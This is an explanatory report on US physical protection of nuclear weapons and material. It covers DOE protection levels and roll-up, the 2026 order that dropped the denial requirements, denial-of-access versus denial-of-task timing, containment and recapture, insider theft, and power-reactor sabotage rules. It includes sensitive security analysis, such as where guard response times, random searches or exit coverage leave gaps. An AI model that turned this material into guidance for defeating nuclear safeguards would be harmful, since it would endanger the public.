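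Protection levels rank assets by the consequences of losing them, from PL-1 for the worst down to PL-8. PL-1 to PL-4 cover weapons and the larger quantities of nuclear material, and their storage rules were public. Those rules closely resemble the ones DOE wrote in 1994 for its attractiveness levels, so the last column below is a reasonable guess at what each level contains.

| Level | Required area | Required storage | Probable contents |
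|---|---|---|---|
| PL-1 | Material access area | Vault, underground if built after July 15, 1994 | Assembled weapons and test devices |
| PL-2 | Material access area | Vault, unless a federal official accepted the risk of another arrangement | Category I metal and other pure products |
| PL-3 | Material access area | Vault or vault-type room | Category I oxides, solutions and similar material |
| PL-4 | Protected area | Vault or vault-type room, with the same exception as PL-2 | Category II material |

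Levels below these covered dangerous chemicals, germs and radioactive sources, along with ordinary property and smaller amounts of nuclear material.

Under the 2021 order, a protected area needed two continuous fences, at least 6 metres apart, with sensors to detect intruders. A material access area could not share a boundary with the protected area around it, so that nobody could get through both barriers at once. People entering had to present a badge, a personal code and a biometric feature such as a fingerprint. On the way out they passed through detectors for nuclear material and for metal, since someone could use metal to shield nuclear material from detection.

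A vault had to delay a break-in for at least as long as 8 inches of reinforced concrete would, or longer if the site's analysis showed that it needed to. Its openings also needed alarms. These measures help with both denial and containment, because a thick wall gives guards time to reach the attackers before they get in, and an exit detector may catch an employee leaving with material. But even where the rules allowed containment, DOE did not want sites to depend on retaking a vault, and it told them to place barriers and other delaying devices at the target "to reduce reliance on recapture operations".

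### When smaller amounts add up

The roll-up rule stops a site from escaping the strictest storage rules by dividing a Category I quantity among several rooms.

The arithmetic has to allow for material in different forms. In its 2026 order, the Department of Energy gives factors that convert high-grade material such as oxide into an equivalent weight of metal. The factor is one third for plutonium and one quarter for U-235. Suppose one room holds 1.5 kg of plutonium metal, which is Category II, and another holds 1.8 kg of plutonium in oxide, which is only Category III. The combined equivalent is

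1.5 + 1.8 ÷ 3 = 2.1 kg

This is above the 2 kg limit for metal, so thieves who emptied both rooms would have a Category I quantity.

Whether the site must then protect both rooms as Category I depends on whether thieves could plausibly combine material from both. In 1988 DOE required sites to analyze this risk if their total inventory outside material access areas and certain alarmed processes reached a Category I quantity. By 2021 a site had to give the material the higher protection if roll-up to Category I or II could occur, unless an analysis showed that this was not credible. A site relying on such an analysis had to keep whatever made roll-up implausible. For example, if the analysis relied on a locked gate between two buildings, the site could not remove the gate to save money.

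A site may also conclude that it has less Category I material to protect if it plans for a smaller group of attackers. Two people may have time to empty one room before the guards arrive, while eight could split up and empty several.

### Does any denial requirement survive in 2026?

On August 5, 2026, the Department of Energy approved DOE O 470.7, which replaced eight security orders for the facilities it covers, including DOE O 473.1A on physical protection and DOE O 473.2A on the guard force. The department wanted to replace "prescriptive, one-size-fits-all methods" with an approach that matches money and staff to the risk at each site.

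The new order does not require denial, containment or recapture. It keeps only pursuit from the old list of strategies. It also drops the protection levels and the 8-inch concrete standard. Each contractor, the company that runs a site for DOE, now sets its own rules for vaults, barriers, storage and exit searches in its federally approved security plan.

Denial may still be required in documents that aren't public. DOE O 470.7 does not cancel the 2016 Design Basis Threat order, which is still the baseline for planning at NNSA's sites. The 2003 version of that order prescribed protection strategies. If the current one does too, NNSA sites with weapons or large stocks of material probably still have to practise denial for some of those weapons or stocks. Other branches of DOE now set their own limits for acceptable risk and make their own assumptions about attackers, so a denial requirement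 at one of their sites would have to come from the site's own plan or from a contract.

Cancelling a DOE order does not change a contract that already includes it, so the older rules could remain binding under existing contracts for a while. But some contracts changed quickly. *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which lists the DOE orders that bind Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, shows that the new order was added on August 18, 2026. The physical protection and guard force orders were removed the same day, while the Design Basis Threat order remained.

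An approved plan has the same force as a DOE order, and the government can fine a contractor for violating it. Only federal officials may accept a security risk, and DOE lawyers and headquarters security staff also review the plans. So the government can still enforce denial at a site whose plan includes it, but the published rules no longer require any plan to include it.

### The case for local plans

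DOE presented the change as part of a much larger clean-up of its directives. In the first phase, the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives so that scientists and engineers could spend more time on their main work, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026). Berkeley Lab told its staff in *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) that modernization meant "applying requirements in a smarter, more effective way" and would not weaken security. These assurances cover the whole package and don't explain why vault standards or protection strategies in particular needed to be removed.

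DOE's own history provides a better argument. Besides ordering denial everywhere in 2001, the department put every site on higher alert. GAO found that the higher alert cost each site between $18,000 and nearly $200,000 a week in unplanned spending, mostly for overtime. It also left guards tired and short of training, and one site had to postpone buying weapons that could stop armoured vehicles. Most sites had not used their usual models and mock battles to test whether the extra measures worked.

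A manager with more freedom might have bought the weapons first. A national rule also can't easily account for differences between sites, such as the distance from the fence to the vault or the form of the material inside. A performance standard lets a site with long open approaches spend less on concrete and more on sensors, as long as the guards arrive in time.

### The case against

Much of the published criticism concerns an earlier, narrower order, DOE's *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025). DOE approved it in August 2025 for facilities under the office that promotes civilian nuclear power, including new experimental reactors. Some of these reactors are commercial designs being built outside the national laboratories (Michigan Public, 2026). DOE shared the new rules with the companies involved but did not release them to the public until after journalists had obtained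 them.

*The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026), a National Public Radio investigation, found that seven security directives totalling more than 500 pages had become a single 23-page order. Chapters on securing nuclear material had been reduced to bullet points. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the nuclear industry, said the order let companies "write their own ticket as far as security goes". He was especially worried because several of the new reactor designs use uranium enriched to a higher level, which could attract thieves.

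DOE O 470.7, the 2026 order, repeats much of the 2025 order's wording, including the passages on roll-up and locally written strategies, so some of the criticism still applies. But the 2025 order was looser in two important ways. It replaced the Design Basis Threat order for the facilities it covered, and it treated a security plan as approved if the responsible official raised no written objection within five business days. Under the 2026 order, NNSA keeps the design basis threat, and silence does not count as approval.

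Christopher Hanson, a former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), raised a more practical objection to the 2025 changes. He told Brumfiel that explicit rules had shown contractors how to comply, and that cutting them might bring more flexibility but less clarity. The failed directive of 2001 supports his concern. DOE had not defined "denial" consistently, so the word meant different things at different sites, and the department had to settle the definition in 2003 before it could enforce anything. Now that each site writes its own strategy, the same confusion could return.

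A more serious problem is who decides how large a threat to plan for. Budgets influenced that decision even when DOE made it centrally. Outside NNSA, the branches that pay for the guards now also describe the attackers and set the limits for acceptable risk. If they assume a smaller group of attackers, they can justify fewer guards and may find fewer cases of roll-up. Federal approval is a check on this, but the approving official may work for the same branch and under the same budget.

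The harm from a mistake would also fall mostly on other people. A site saves money by accepting a slightly higher risk, while a stolen bomb could go off in a city a thousand miles away. Local judgement seems a fair way to avoid waste for lower categories of material, where a loss would do limited harm, but it is much harder to defend for Category I. The 2021 order already let sites adapt their barriers and guard plans to local conditions, and its published text required only that they address denial or containment. Keeping that sentence would have burdened sites very little, and it would have given outsiders a minimum to hold DOE to.

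### When a private company holds the material

Private companies, rather than NNSA or another branch of DOE, store and process some Category I material under contract, mostly for DOE. The NRC regulates these companies, and DOE O 470.7 does not apply to activities the NRC regulates.

The NRC's long-standing rules for such sites are in 10 CFR 73.45 and 10 CFR 73.46. Section 73.45 sets out what a protection system must achieve, which includes keeping unauthorized people out of material access areas and letting only authorized material leave. Section 73.46 covers the barriers, alarms, guards and procedures. In an attack, armed responders must place themselves between the attackers and the material access areas and intercept anyone leaving with material. This amounts to denial with containment as a fallback, though the rules don't use DOE's terms.

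But the two agencies planned for different attackers. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) found that DOE had relied on an intelligence assessment of threats to nuclear weapon facilities. The NRC had helped write the assessment but believed it did not apply to commercial sites. The NRC limited its own design basis threat to what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat, and considered anything larger the government's responsibility.

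That division of labour makes sense only if the government can arrive in time. If DOE officials were right that an attack would end before outside help arrived, soldiers and police could help to recapture a building or search for stolen plutonium, but they could not deny attackers access to the material. The delay in outside help would most benefit attackers who wanted to build a device on the site. GAO also found that the two agencies had not fully shared classified information since September 2001 about how someone might misuse Category I material, which planners would need to judge that danger.

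In 2007 the private guards also had less legal authority than DOE's to acquire fully automatic weapons or use deadly force to protect the material. The NRC was working on a rule to allow heavier weapons and expected it to take one or two years, but did not publish the final version until 2023. DOE also had better computer models and a more developed programme of mock attacks, although the NRC was starting to catch up.

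None of these differences came from the material. A kilogram of highly enriched uranium is equally useful to a bomb-maker whether it comes from a government vault or a company's, so a well-informed thief would choose the easier target, which in 2007 was probably the company's vault. The comparison is harder to make now because DOE can rewrite its orders internally and leaves most of the detail to plans that the public never sees, while the NRC's requirements are in published regulations that the government can change only after public notice and comment.

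## Is it enough to stop intruders finishing, or must they never reach the target?

In 2003 the Department of Energy (DOE) decided that any site where attackers might be able to build a nuclear device had to adopt either denial of access, which means keeping attackers from reaching the target, or denial of task, which means stopping them before they finish. Denial of task is the looser standard, and whether it is safe depends mostly on how long the attackers would need once they reached the target.

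### Where each strategy draws the line

GAO described denial of access as requiring guards to engage and neutralize attackers "before they can acquire hands-on access to the assets". Denial of task requires "prevention and/or neutralization" before the attackers complete a specific task, such as stealing a weapon. The word "prevention" suggests that a barrier could be enough if it delayed the attackers until they gave up.

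The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, uses the same two terms but defines denial of access as keeping attackers out of the "target area". An intruder inside a vault where the plutonium is still locked in a cage has defeated denial of access under the IAEA's definition, but not under GAO's. A site has to choose between these definitions before it calculates anything, because the cage might take several minutes to open.

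The IAEA's definition of denial of task also covers "any insiders involved". This matters because guards can't deny access to a technician who works in the vault. They can only stop the technician from finishing a theft or an act of sabotage, and only if somebody notices it. DOE's most sensitive sites therefore use a two-person rule, so nobody is alone with the material.

### The time from access to harm

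Let A be the time from the first alarm until the attackers reach the target, and H the time from then until they cause the harm. R is the guards' response time, and F is the time they need to win the fight. The guards succeed if:

Denial of access: R + F ≤ A

Denial of task: R + F ≤ A + H

Denial of access and denial of task differ only by H, the time the attackers need at the target to finish. If H is close to zero, denial of task gives the guards almost no extra time, and they have to stop the attackers before they reach the target. If H is ten minutes, guards who would be much too late to deny access may still have ample time to stop the attackers finishing.

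Planners can sometimes leave F out of the first condition. Guards who block the only corridor to a vault stop the attackers' progress as soon as the fight begins, however long it lasts. A fight is less likely to stop their progress at the target, where one attacker can shoot while another keeps working.

Suppose attackers reach the target 150 seconds after the alarm, the guards need 200 seconds to respond, and the fight lasts 40 seconds. The guards are too late for denial of access. Denial of task works if H, the time the attackers need at the target, is at least 200 + 40 − 150 = 90 seconds. If planners expect the attackers' job to take 600 seconds, the attackers would have to work more than six times as fast as expected to win. If planners expect it to take 100 seconds, the attackers would win by finishing 11 seconds early.

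Using an average for H can hide the danger. Suppose four out of five groups of attackers would need 600 seconds, but the fifth has a tool that does the job in 30. The average is 486 seconds, more than five times what the guards need, but they would still lose to one group in five.

### A finished weapon

DOE required denial of task for assembled weapons and test devices that terrorists might try to steal. Thieves who reach a weapon still have to free it from its storage, move it and load it onto a vehicle, and a site can slow each step. The IAEA's design guidance lists strong storage-room doors, double-layer steel cages and tie-downs as ways to add delay at the target. Delay there is especially useful because attackers face it whichever route they took, and probably after the alarm has sounded.

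But DOE's 2003 planning assumptions also included attackers who wanted to set off a weapon where it stood. Whether they could do so, and how long it would take, depends on the weapon's safety and security features, the details of which are secret. DOE classed any such detonation with improvised nuclear devices, so a site with finished weapons might also have needed to deny attackers access to them.

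In general, planners have to work out H separately for each thing the attackers might want to do, then plan for the shortest plausible time.

Weapons also travel between DOE sites and military bases, where the Department of Defense guards them. The department says it signed an agreement with DOE in 2011 to develop common standards for the physical security of weapons and special nuclear material.

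### Material that attackers could use on the spot

DOE's 1994 manual counted a credible threat to set off an improvised nuclear device as harm. Under that definition, H may be close to zero even if building the device would take much longer.

For an actual detonation, H depends on the form of the material and on the attackers' knowledge and equipment. DOE's secrecy made it hard for security managers to estimate H for their own sites. At least one official at a National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) site believed that nobody had fully worked out the possible scenarios.

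A planner can't show that denial of task will work without knowing H. Denial of access doesn't depend on H, so it is the sensible default for an unassessed site with enough material. The site could relax this requirement if specialists later found that attackers would need a long time to complete their task.

DOE did the reverse and let its cleanup sites keep using containment until the Secretary of Energy decided which sites had this problem. That decision could have required a site to adopt what GAO called a "more demanding and costly protection strategy".

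### A research reactor

Research reactors produce neutrons for experiments, training and making medical isotopes. NNSA's *M2* (2025), a training module from a workshop on protecting these reactors from sabotage, counts 220 in 53 countries. IAEA guidance bases protection against theft on the category of the nuclear material, and protection against sabotage on the possible radiological consequences. Each government decides which consequences are unacceptable, so two countries could protect similar reactors differently.

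NNSA's *M5-D* (2025), the workshop's module on response forces, gives a separate strategy for each danger:

| Danger | Primary strategy | Secondary strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage with unacceptable radiological consequences | Denial of access or denial of task | Minimize and mitigate the harm |
| Theft of nuclear material | Containment | Locate and recover the material |

The workshop's fictional reactor shows the reason for the difference. In NNSA's *M4* (2025), each fresh fuel element weighs 15 kg and contains 450 grams of U-235. The site must prevent the theft of 10 kg of U-235, so thieves would have to remove 23 elements, weighing 345 kg in total. That amount is Category II under the international system, although DOE would put uranium of this enrichment in Category IV. Four people carrying two elements each would need three trips, which gives guards time to close the exits, whereas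 saboteurs would not need to remove any fuel.

The module on response forces treats sabotage as successful once attackers are in a target area with the equipment and time to finish, even if they haven't damaged anything yet. This standard falls between the two kinds of denial. The guards would not have failed if intruders entered the reactor hall, as long as the intruders lacked the tools or the time to do any harm.

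It would be risky to assume that saboteurs will lack tools. *Unique Research Reactor Features potentially impacting Nuclear Security* (Lolich, Kryuchenkov and Adelfang, 2013) lists the tools and operating equipment already at these reactors among the features that complicate security. An estimate of H based only on what saboteurs could carry through the fence may therefore be too long.

A site also has to decide which rooms count as target areas. The current international guidance is the IAEA's *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024). If the site leaves out a room from which saboteurs could do serious damage, its guards could keep attackers out of every target area and still fail to prevent that damage.

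Many of the guards' difficulties at a research reactor arise because outside help is far away. At the fictional reactor, the first two police officers can arrive within 15 minutes, and a 15-person army tactical team within 90 minutes. If the site relied on the army team for denial of access, its barriers would have to keep the saboteurs out for 90 minutes after the alarm. The IAEA's *Developing a Nuclear Security Contingency Plan for Nuclear Facilities* also warns that outside forces may take a long time to arrive and may not know the facility well.

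NNSA's workshop therefore favours a dedicated force at or near the site in many situations, with local police mostly handling minor incidents and controlling the surrounding area. A reactor that depends entirely on distant help may be unable to carry out its denial strategy.

Guards also may not know at first whether intruders have come to steal or to sabotage. Where both kinds of target share an area, the IAEA calls for the stricter of the two sets of protection requirements. This probably means guards should try to keep intruders out of a reactor building even if theft seems more likely, because wrongly assuming theft would give saboteurs the time they needed.

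### Guessing the attackers' skill and tools

Denial of task lets guards come from farther away, so a site can post fewer of them near the target. It also avoids some of the rebuilding that made a full switch to denial of access expensive for DOE's sites. But the guards' success then depends on an estimate of H.

Planners can rarely measure H directly. Under the IAEA's guidance on evaluating security systems, they should use models where direct tests would be unsafe, destructive or too expensive, and can turn to expert judgement where data are missing. These problems are likely to be worst at the target itself, because a test crew can cut through a spare door but can't safely rehearse sabotage on a working reactor or try to set off a real weapon.

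The estimate also depends on which tools planners expect the attackers to have. DOE issued its design basis threat in May 2003 but did not issue the classified list of the attackers' possible weapons, tactics and capabilities until February 2004. By April 2004, when GAO reported, DOE had added heavier weapons to the list and was still reviewing intelligence for further changes. Each addition could shorten a task time that a site had already used in its plans.

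GAO's account of the dispute over the number of attackers raises a similar problem. DOE's security officials said they planned for threats over the next five years, while the intelligence agencies' assessment looked ten years ahead. Five years may be reasonable for deciding how many guards to hire, but it seems short for a vault that may stand for decades. A barrier that takes ten minutes to cut through today may take much less time once better tools are on sale.

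The Department of Energy's rules for guard forces required incident response plans to support stopping attackers "before completion of adversary task times", so even a site that practised denial of access had to estimate how long attackers would take to get through its outer barriers. But such a site could test most of those barriers, and it did not have to guess what attackers would do once inside.

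### Relying on the first alarm

Denial of access avoids the uncertainty about H, but it gives the guards much less room for error. According to NNSA's module on response forces, planners normally treat the boundary of the protected area as the critical detection point and assume that the site is certain to detect attackers there. If the real chance of detection there is 0.9, the defence can succeed at most nine times in ten, however good the guards are.

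An early alarm also gives guards less information. Intruders at the fence could be heading for any of several buildings, and the first group might be a diversion. Guards who move at once may go to the wrong building, but waiting to find out may lose them their only chance to get in front of the attackers. According to the module, they should keep monitoring the attack and redeploy as needed, which requires working radios. In a 2005 review of some of DOE's sites, GAO found that 66 of the 105 guards it interviewed did not always have dependable radio communications. Lost messages are harmful under any strategy, but most harmful where guards have only seconds to spare.

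A site can reduce both problems by trying to deny access and also making the target slow to steal or damage. The guards try to stop the attackers outside, and if the guards are late, a cage or tie-down gives them another chance. Planners should treat that extra time as a reserve and rely on it only if even skilled, well-equipped attackers would need far longer to get past the cage or tie-down than the guards need to respond.

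A reserve of this kind is easier to build against thieves than against saboteurs. For example, the IAEA suggests that smoke and foam may work better against theft than sabotage, perhaps because thieves have to find the material and then get out with it.

### DOE's weapons sites become stricter

DOE raised the number of attackers in its design basis threat again in 2004 and gave sites until October 2008 to prepare. GAO reported in 2005 that officials expected to need better security technology, fewer storage locations and an "elite force" modelled on US Special Forces.

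By January 2009, the *Physical Security Systems* page on NNSA's website described a "denial" strategy to block an enemy's access to a nuclear weapon or "large stores of special nuclear material". This went further than the 2003 policy, which had required only containment with recapture against theft of material. The emphasis on access suggests NNSA had chosen the stricter kind of denial, at least for its largest stocks.

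NNSA had also made denial of access more practical. It had hardened its vaults and begun moving material into fewer places, so that guards would have fewer buildings to defend at once. It had given guards control over wider areas around the material, which could let them meet attackers further from it. NNSA kept recapture and recovery as a backup, so that attackers who reached the material would have to fight their way out with it.

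## When may intruders be contained inside, and how is a lost building retaken?

Attackers who reach nuclear material have to fight their way out only if guards close the exits in time. For some material, containment is a reasonable risk, because thieves gain very little if they can't leave. But armed attackers are then still inside one of the site's buildings, and someone has to go in after them unless they surrender.

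### From the alarm to a closed boundary

Once an operator has confirmed the alarm, guards following a containment plan close the gates and cover the exits. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Response Forces and Protective Strategy* (2025), the response module from the research reactor workshop, describes the next steps when thieves are after fuel. The guards try to slow and weaken them on their way to the fuel store, cover their possible escape routes and keep them from using a vehicle. Local police form an outer ring and set up roadblocks. A tactical team then arrives to retake the area.

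The guards at the exits have to hold the boundary until help comes, without having to win a fight inside the building. Help could take 90 minutes to arrive at the workshop's fictional reactor.

The workshop module advises sites to agree in advance with police and soldiers on who takes command and how the forces will link up. The Department of Energy's *Protective Force Program Manual* (2000) required sites with Category I or II material to keep "target folders" for outside agencies. The folders described the buildings, their entrances and exits, good observation points and the location of the material.

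The siege ends in surrender or an assault. Trapped thieves may give up once they see they can't escape. The Department of Energy (DOE) wanted its crisis negotiators to practise with the assault team twice a year.

### Why leaving is harder than getting in

Thieves on their way out have already passed most of the site's alarms, so the guards have had several chances to detect them. The thieves are also carrying a load, and the guards know roughly where they are starting from. The site can make their route out more predictable. The Department of Defense's *Security of Nuclear Reactors and Special Nuclear Materials* (1990) required barriers that funnelled people and vehicles through a central point, and alarms on every unstaffed exit.

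The same directive allowed weaker protection, with approval, for a single item weighing more than 5,000 pounds. It exempted material that gave off more than 100 rems of radiation an hour at three feet, which could give an unshielded thief a fatal dose within a few hours. Both provisions make sense only if being hard to carry away helps protect the material.

But planners can easily overestimate how long thieves will take to leave, because thieves who cut through a wall on the way in can leave through the same hole. The guards also have to cover every exit, so their response time is the time they need to reach the last one.

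At the invented site with three finish lines, an alarm at the vault leaves the guards 260 seconds before the thieves cross the site boundary. Suppose the guards can cover three exits within 200 seconds but need 300 seconds to reach a fourth. Thieves who use the fourth exit will escape if the vault alarm is the first to detect them, even though the guards' average time is only 225 seconds. Only the fence and door alarms come early enough for the guards to reach that exit in time, so the probability of interruption (PI) falls from 0.998 to 0.98.

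The guards also have to hold each exit once they get there. If they have a 95 percent chance of holding each of four exits, and the thieves can find whichever one is weak, the boundary holds 0.95⁴ = 81 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent if there were a single exit.

### Which material is containment enough for?

DOE's 1994 manual accepted containment for Category II material and for some Category I material. The Department of Defense's 1990 directive distinguished more sharply between the two categories. For Category I material, guards had to be able to neutralize attackers "in less time than adversaries require to complete their objective". For Category II, they only had to be able to respond to an alarm within a time set by the site's plan. Yet the Department considered both categories vital to national security and allowed guards to use deadly force to prevent the theft of either.

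The lower standard for Category II is reasonable if the material is too little for a bomb, but a siege gives intruders time to collect more. If guards surround a complex with several Category II stores, the intruders might spend an hour going from room to room and gather a Category I quantity. A site that relies on containment should therefore set the boundary so that all the material inside adds up to less than Category I.

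A research reactor that uses low-enriched fuel is a better candidate for containment, because thieves would have to carry so much of it. At the workshop's fictional reactor, thieves would succeed only when they got all 345 kg of fuel out of the protected area.

The Department of Defense replaced its 1990 directive with *DoD Procedures for Security of Nuclear Reactors and Special Nuclear Materials (SNM)* (2006), which is not public. The 1990 directive shows how the department once divided the two categories, but outsiders can't tell whether it still divides them that way.

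### Harm inside the boundary

Containment gives the attackers time as well as the guards. If the attackers can cause harm without leaving, the guards have to retake the building before that happens, the same deadline they face under denial of task. At the fictional reactor, retaking the building would take two hours, with 90 minutes for the army to arrive and 30 minutes to plan and win the assault. Saboteurs who needed ten minutes would have finished long before then.

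Thieves who find every exit blocked might also change their aim and threaten to damage the reactor. A site that relies on containment therefore has to consider what trapped attackers could do with whatever is inside the boundary.

Hostages make this worse. Reactor operators may have to stay in the building during an attack. The U.S. Army's *Security of Nuclear Reactors and Special Nuclear Materials* (1993) required a communications link between the alarm station and staff who remained inside during reactor operations. If the attackers take operators hostage, the guards have good reason to negotiate, but the delay may give the attackers time to cause harm.

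The attackers might also try to drive out with a hostage and the material. The Department of Defense's 1990 directive required guards to take "all possible actions" to prevent theft, within its limits on deadly force. This suggests that the guards should keep the gate closed, terrible as that order would be to carry out.

### Material that leaves without the thieves

Blocking positions stop people and vehicles, but a small object might still get over a fence. The smallest Category II quantity of plutonium metal takes up only about 20 cubic centimetres. Someone could throw that to an accomplice outside, or a drone could carry it. The fictional reactor's heavy fuel elements would be much harder to move this way.

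Planners therefore can't tell from the category alone whether containment will work. DOE recognized this in 1994, when it told sites to consider how easily their material could be carried and hidden, as well as its category.

The safest remedy is probably to draw the boundary at the building's walls and roof, so that anything leaving has to pass through a door or hole that the guards can watch. A fence can still serve as a second boundary if guards can see what happens outside it. The Department of Defense required lit, open ground by the fence, with a clear view of both sides. An outer ring of police might also catch the accomplice. If the material gets past the police, the site has to recover it.

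### The thief who raises no alarm

Guards can't begin containment if they don't know about the theft. If an employee hides material under a coat and leaves at the end of a shift, the guards won't have taken up blocking positions.

A 1990 Department of Defense directive required measures to prevent an authorized person acting alone from stealing Category I material. A site could do this by having at least two cleared and knowledgeable people observe the area. They could be doing other work, as long as they could raise the alarm in time to prevent the theft.

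The directive was less strict about searches. It told sites to prevent nuclear material from leaving areas with Category II or greater quantities, but required only random searches of people with authorized access. If guards searched one person in five and always found hidden material, an employee who took everything in a single trip would have an 80 percent chance of avoiding a search. Over five trips, the chance of avoiding every search would fall to 0.8⁵ = 33 percent. Random searches therefore work better against someone who takes a little at a time than against someone who needs only one trip. DOE later required detectors at the exits of material access areas, which closes much of this gap.

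An emergency gives a thief another opportunity, because staff have to be able to leave quickly during a fire, and ambulances and fire engines have to get in. The Department of Defense let emergency vehicles enter without a search, but guards had to keep control of them inside the protected area and search them before they left.

### Retaking the building

Guards may have to retake a building because denial has failed, or because containment has worked and the trapped attackers refuse to surrender.

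The attackers then have most of the advantages the guards had at the start. They can hide behind cover and aim at the few doors the guards must come through. If they have shut themselves in a vault, its concrete now protects them. The guards may also have to hold their fire because of hostages or the nuclear material.

The material can be dangerous even if nobody wants to use it as a weapon. The U.S. Army required commanders to assess the risks of radiation and criticality (an accidental chain reaction) during operations to recover seized material. Intruders who piled up containers without understanding the risk may have made the room unsafe to enter.

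Ordinary guards are poorly prepared for such an assault. In 2000 the Department of Energy required a Special Response Team at every site that received, used, transported or processed Category I material. The team had to be able to storm a stronghold, rescue hostages and fight in the open. Each site had to consider staffing the team with people to make the assault, riflemen who could also act as observers, specialists in breaking through doors, an assault leader and an overall commander.

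Recruits trained by day and by night with live ammunition in a "shoot house", a mock building for practising indoor combat. They also had to practise deciding when not to shoot. Once on the team, they repeated this training at least twice a year. If recapture plans required faster entry than mechanical tools allowed, the site had to train specialists to use explosives.

The team had to be available at all times but did not have to be a separate full-time unit. A site could form it from its guards during an incident, or use a police team that had passed DOE's tests and joined the guards in a mock battle every year. Both options save money, but the guards might already be dead or pinned down, and a police team might arrive too late.

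A site that counts a closed boundary as success can overlook all this. Suppose PI is 0.998 and the guards have a 90 percent chance of holding every exit. Half of all trapped groups surrender, and an assault on the rest succeeds 70 percent of the time. Then:

chance that the material stays on the site = 0.998 × 0.9 = 0.90

chance of getting it back after one assault = 0.998 × 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.76

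The difference between these figures may just mean a longer siege if the attackers can do nothing with the material, but it includes the worst cases for the site if they can assemble a device.

### Regaining control of a nuclear weapon

The military's published policy for nuclear weapons gives guards little room to wait out intruders. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, guards must deny unauthorized access and, if that fails, take "any and all actions necessary" to regain control immediately. They may still need to block the exits, but they can't treat containment as success while attackers hold a weapon.

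The Department of Defense has used the word "denial" in different ways. Its *Security Policy for Protecting Nuclear Weapons* (1988) used it to mean "the nullifying, repulsing, or termination of an attack". The handbook uses it more narrowly, for the forces, technology and structures that deprive attackers of surprise, concealment and favourable terrain. It treats defeating the attackers and regaining control as a separate step.

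The 1988 directive defined access as being close enough to tamper with or damage a weapon. Someone who could shoot the weapon from a distance counted as a threat but did not have access. Entering the area immediately around a weapon normally counted as access, even if the intruder hadn't touched the weapon. This definition is closer to the IAEA's version of denial of access than to GAO's.

Guards who attack immediately can fight near an American nuclear weapon with little fear that a stray bullet will cause a nuclear explosion. The Department of Defense requires that, unless a weapon has received its enabling signals, the chance of a nuclear detonation in an accident or other abnormal event, including a bullet strike, be no more than one in a million. Radioactive material might still scatter, especially from weapons without the less sensitive type of high explosive. An improvised device would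 not have to meet the Department's standard, so attacking people who are trying to build one could be more dangerous than attacking thieves who have a finished weapon.

Little about these rules is public. The current Department of Defense directive, *Security Policy for Protecting Nuclear Weapons* (2015), is a controlled document. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024), which covers weapons in that department's custody, still lists measures to assist "recapture and recovery", so neither department assumes that denial will always work.

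### A silo that guards retook too slowly

In August 2013, inspectors at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana tested whether security forces could retake a missile silo from a simulated enemy within a set time. The forces were too slow, and the base failed its wider safety and security inspection. The Associated Press later obtained a partly censored internal review and described it in a 2014 article, which CBS News published as *AP*. The Air Force had called the failure a "critical deficiency".

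The review mainly blamed poor training. The forces weren't used to complex scenarios, and the missile bases had no standard simulations for practising them. Colonel Robert Stanley, the base's commander at the time, said his airmen were "off by a matter of seconds" and had been confused because inspectors ran the exercise in an unfamiliar way.

If Stanley was right, the forces were close to passing, but real attackers would also do unfamiliar things. The base passed a repeat inspection two months later, which is mildly reassuring, though by then everyone knew what had gone wrong the first time. The Air Force withheld the part of the review that apparently explained the error, so outsiders can't tell whether the problem was a late decision, a slow journey or the assault itself.

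A later exercise at Malmstrom involved more of the base. Thompson's *Interagency exercise paves way for progressive training*, an account by the base's public affairs office, describes airmen arriving by Humvee and helicopter, fighting their way to a launch facility and retaking it. They then gave first aid to simulated casualties, whom a medical team prepared for helicopter evacuation. The exercise took months to plan and was the missile security squadron's first on this scale with other units.

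After the 2013 failure, the Air Force planned, among other fixes, recapture exercises at one silo in each of Malmstrom's three 50-silo squadrons. When the CBS News article appeared, every fix was complete except more extensive practice at the silos, because they stood on private land and the owners first had to sign agreements.

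## How are power reactors defended when the danger is sabotage?

Retaking a reactor building can't undo a meltdown, whereas guards who retake a missile silo get the weapon back. Theft is a smaller worry at a power reactor because fresh fuel is usually low-enriched uranium in heavy assemblies, and used fuel gives off enough radiation to kill a thief who carried it without shielding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore aims its security rules for power reactors mainly at saboteurs who want to release the radioactive material on site.

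### Why closing the exits doesn't help

A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because the radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. The heat drops at once to 6 or 7 percent of full power, and to about 1 percent within a few hours. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, 1 percent is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 40 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water, the fuel overheats and melts.

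Saboteurs who want a meltdown only have to destroy the pumps and other equipment that supply cooling water, so guards who closed the exits would trap them inside with that equipment. A siege would also keep out the operators who might repair the damage.

"Containment" is confusing here because most power reactors also have a containment building, a thick shell that holds in radioactive material if the fuel melts. The building may limit the harm from sabotage, but it is unrelated to the guards' strategy of containment, which means holding the exits.

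### What the guards must prevent

The NRC's rule for power reactors is 10 CFR 73.55. The current text, eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, requires each plant to design its protection to prevent "significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage". (The eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations, here as of July 16, 2026.)

To do this, a plant must be able at all times to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize any attack up to the design basis threat. Interdicting means getting in the attackers' way before they finish, roughly what planners elsewhere call interruption.

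The rule doesn't use the Department of Energy's terms, but it amounts to denial of task. The guards haven't failed if attackers get into the plant, or even destroy some equipment, as long as the fuel stays safe. The plant must still keep vital equipment in "vital areas" behind at least two physical barriers. These areas include the control room, the spent fuel pool and the alarm stations.

### Target sets

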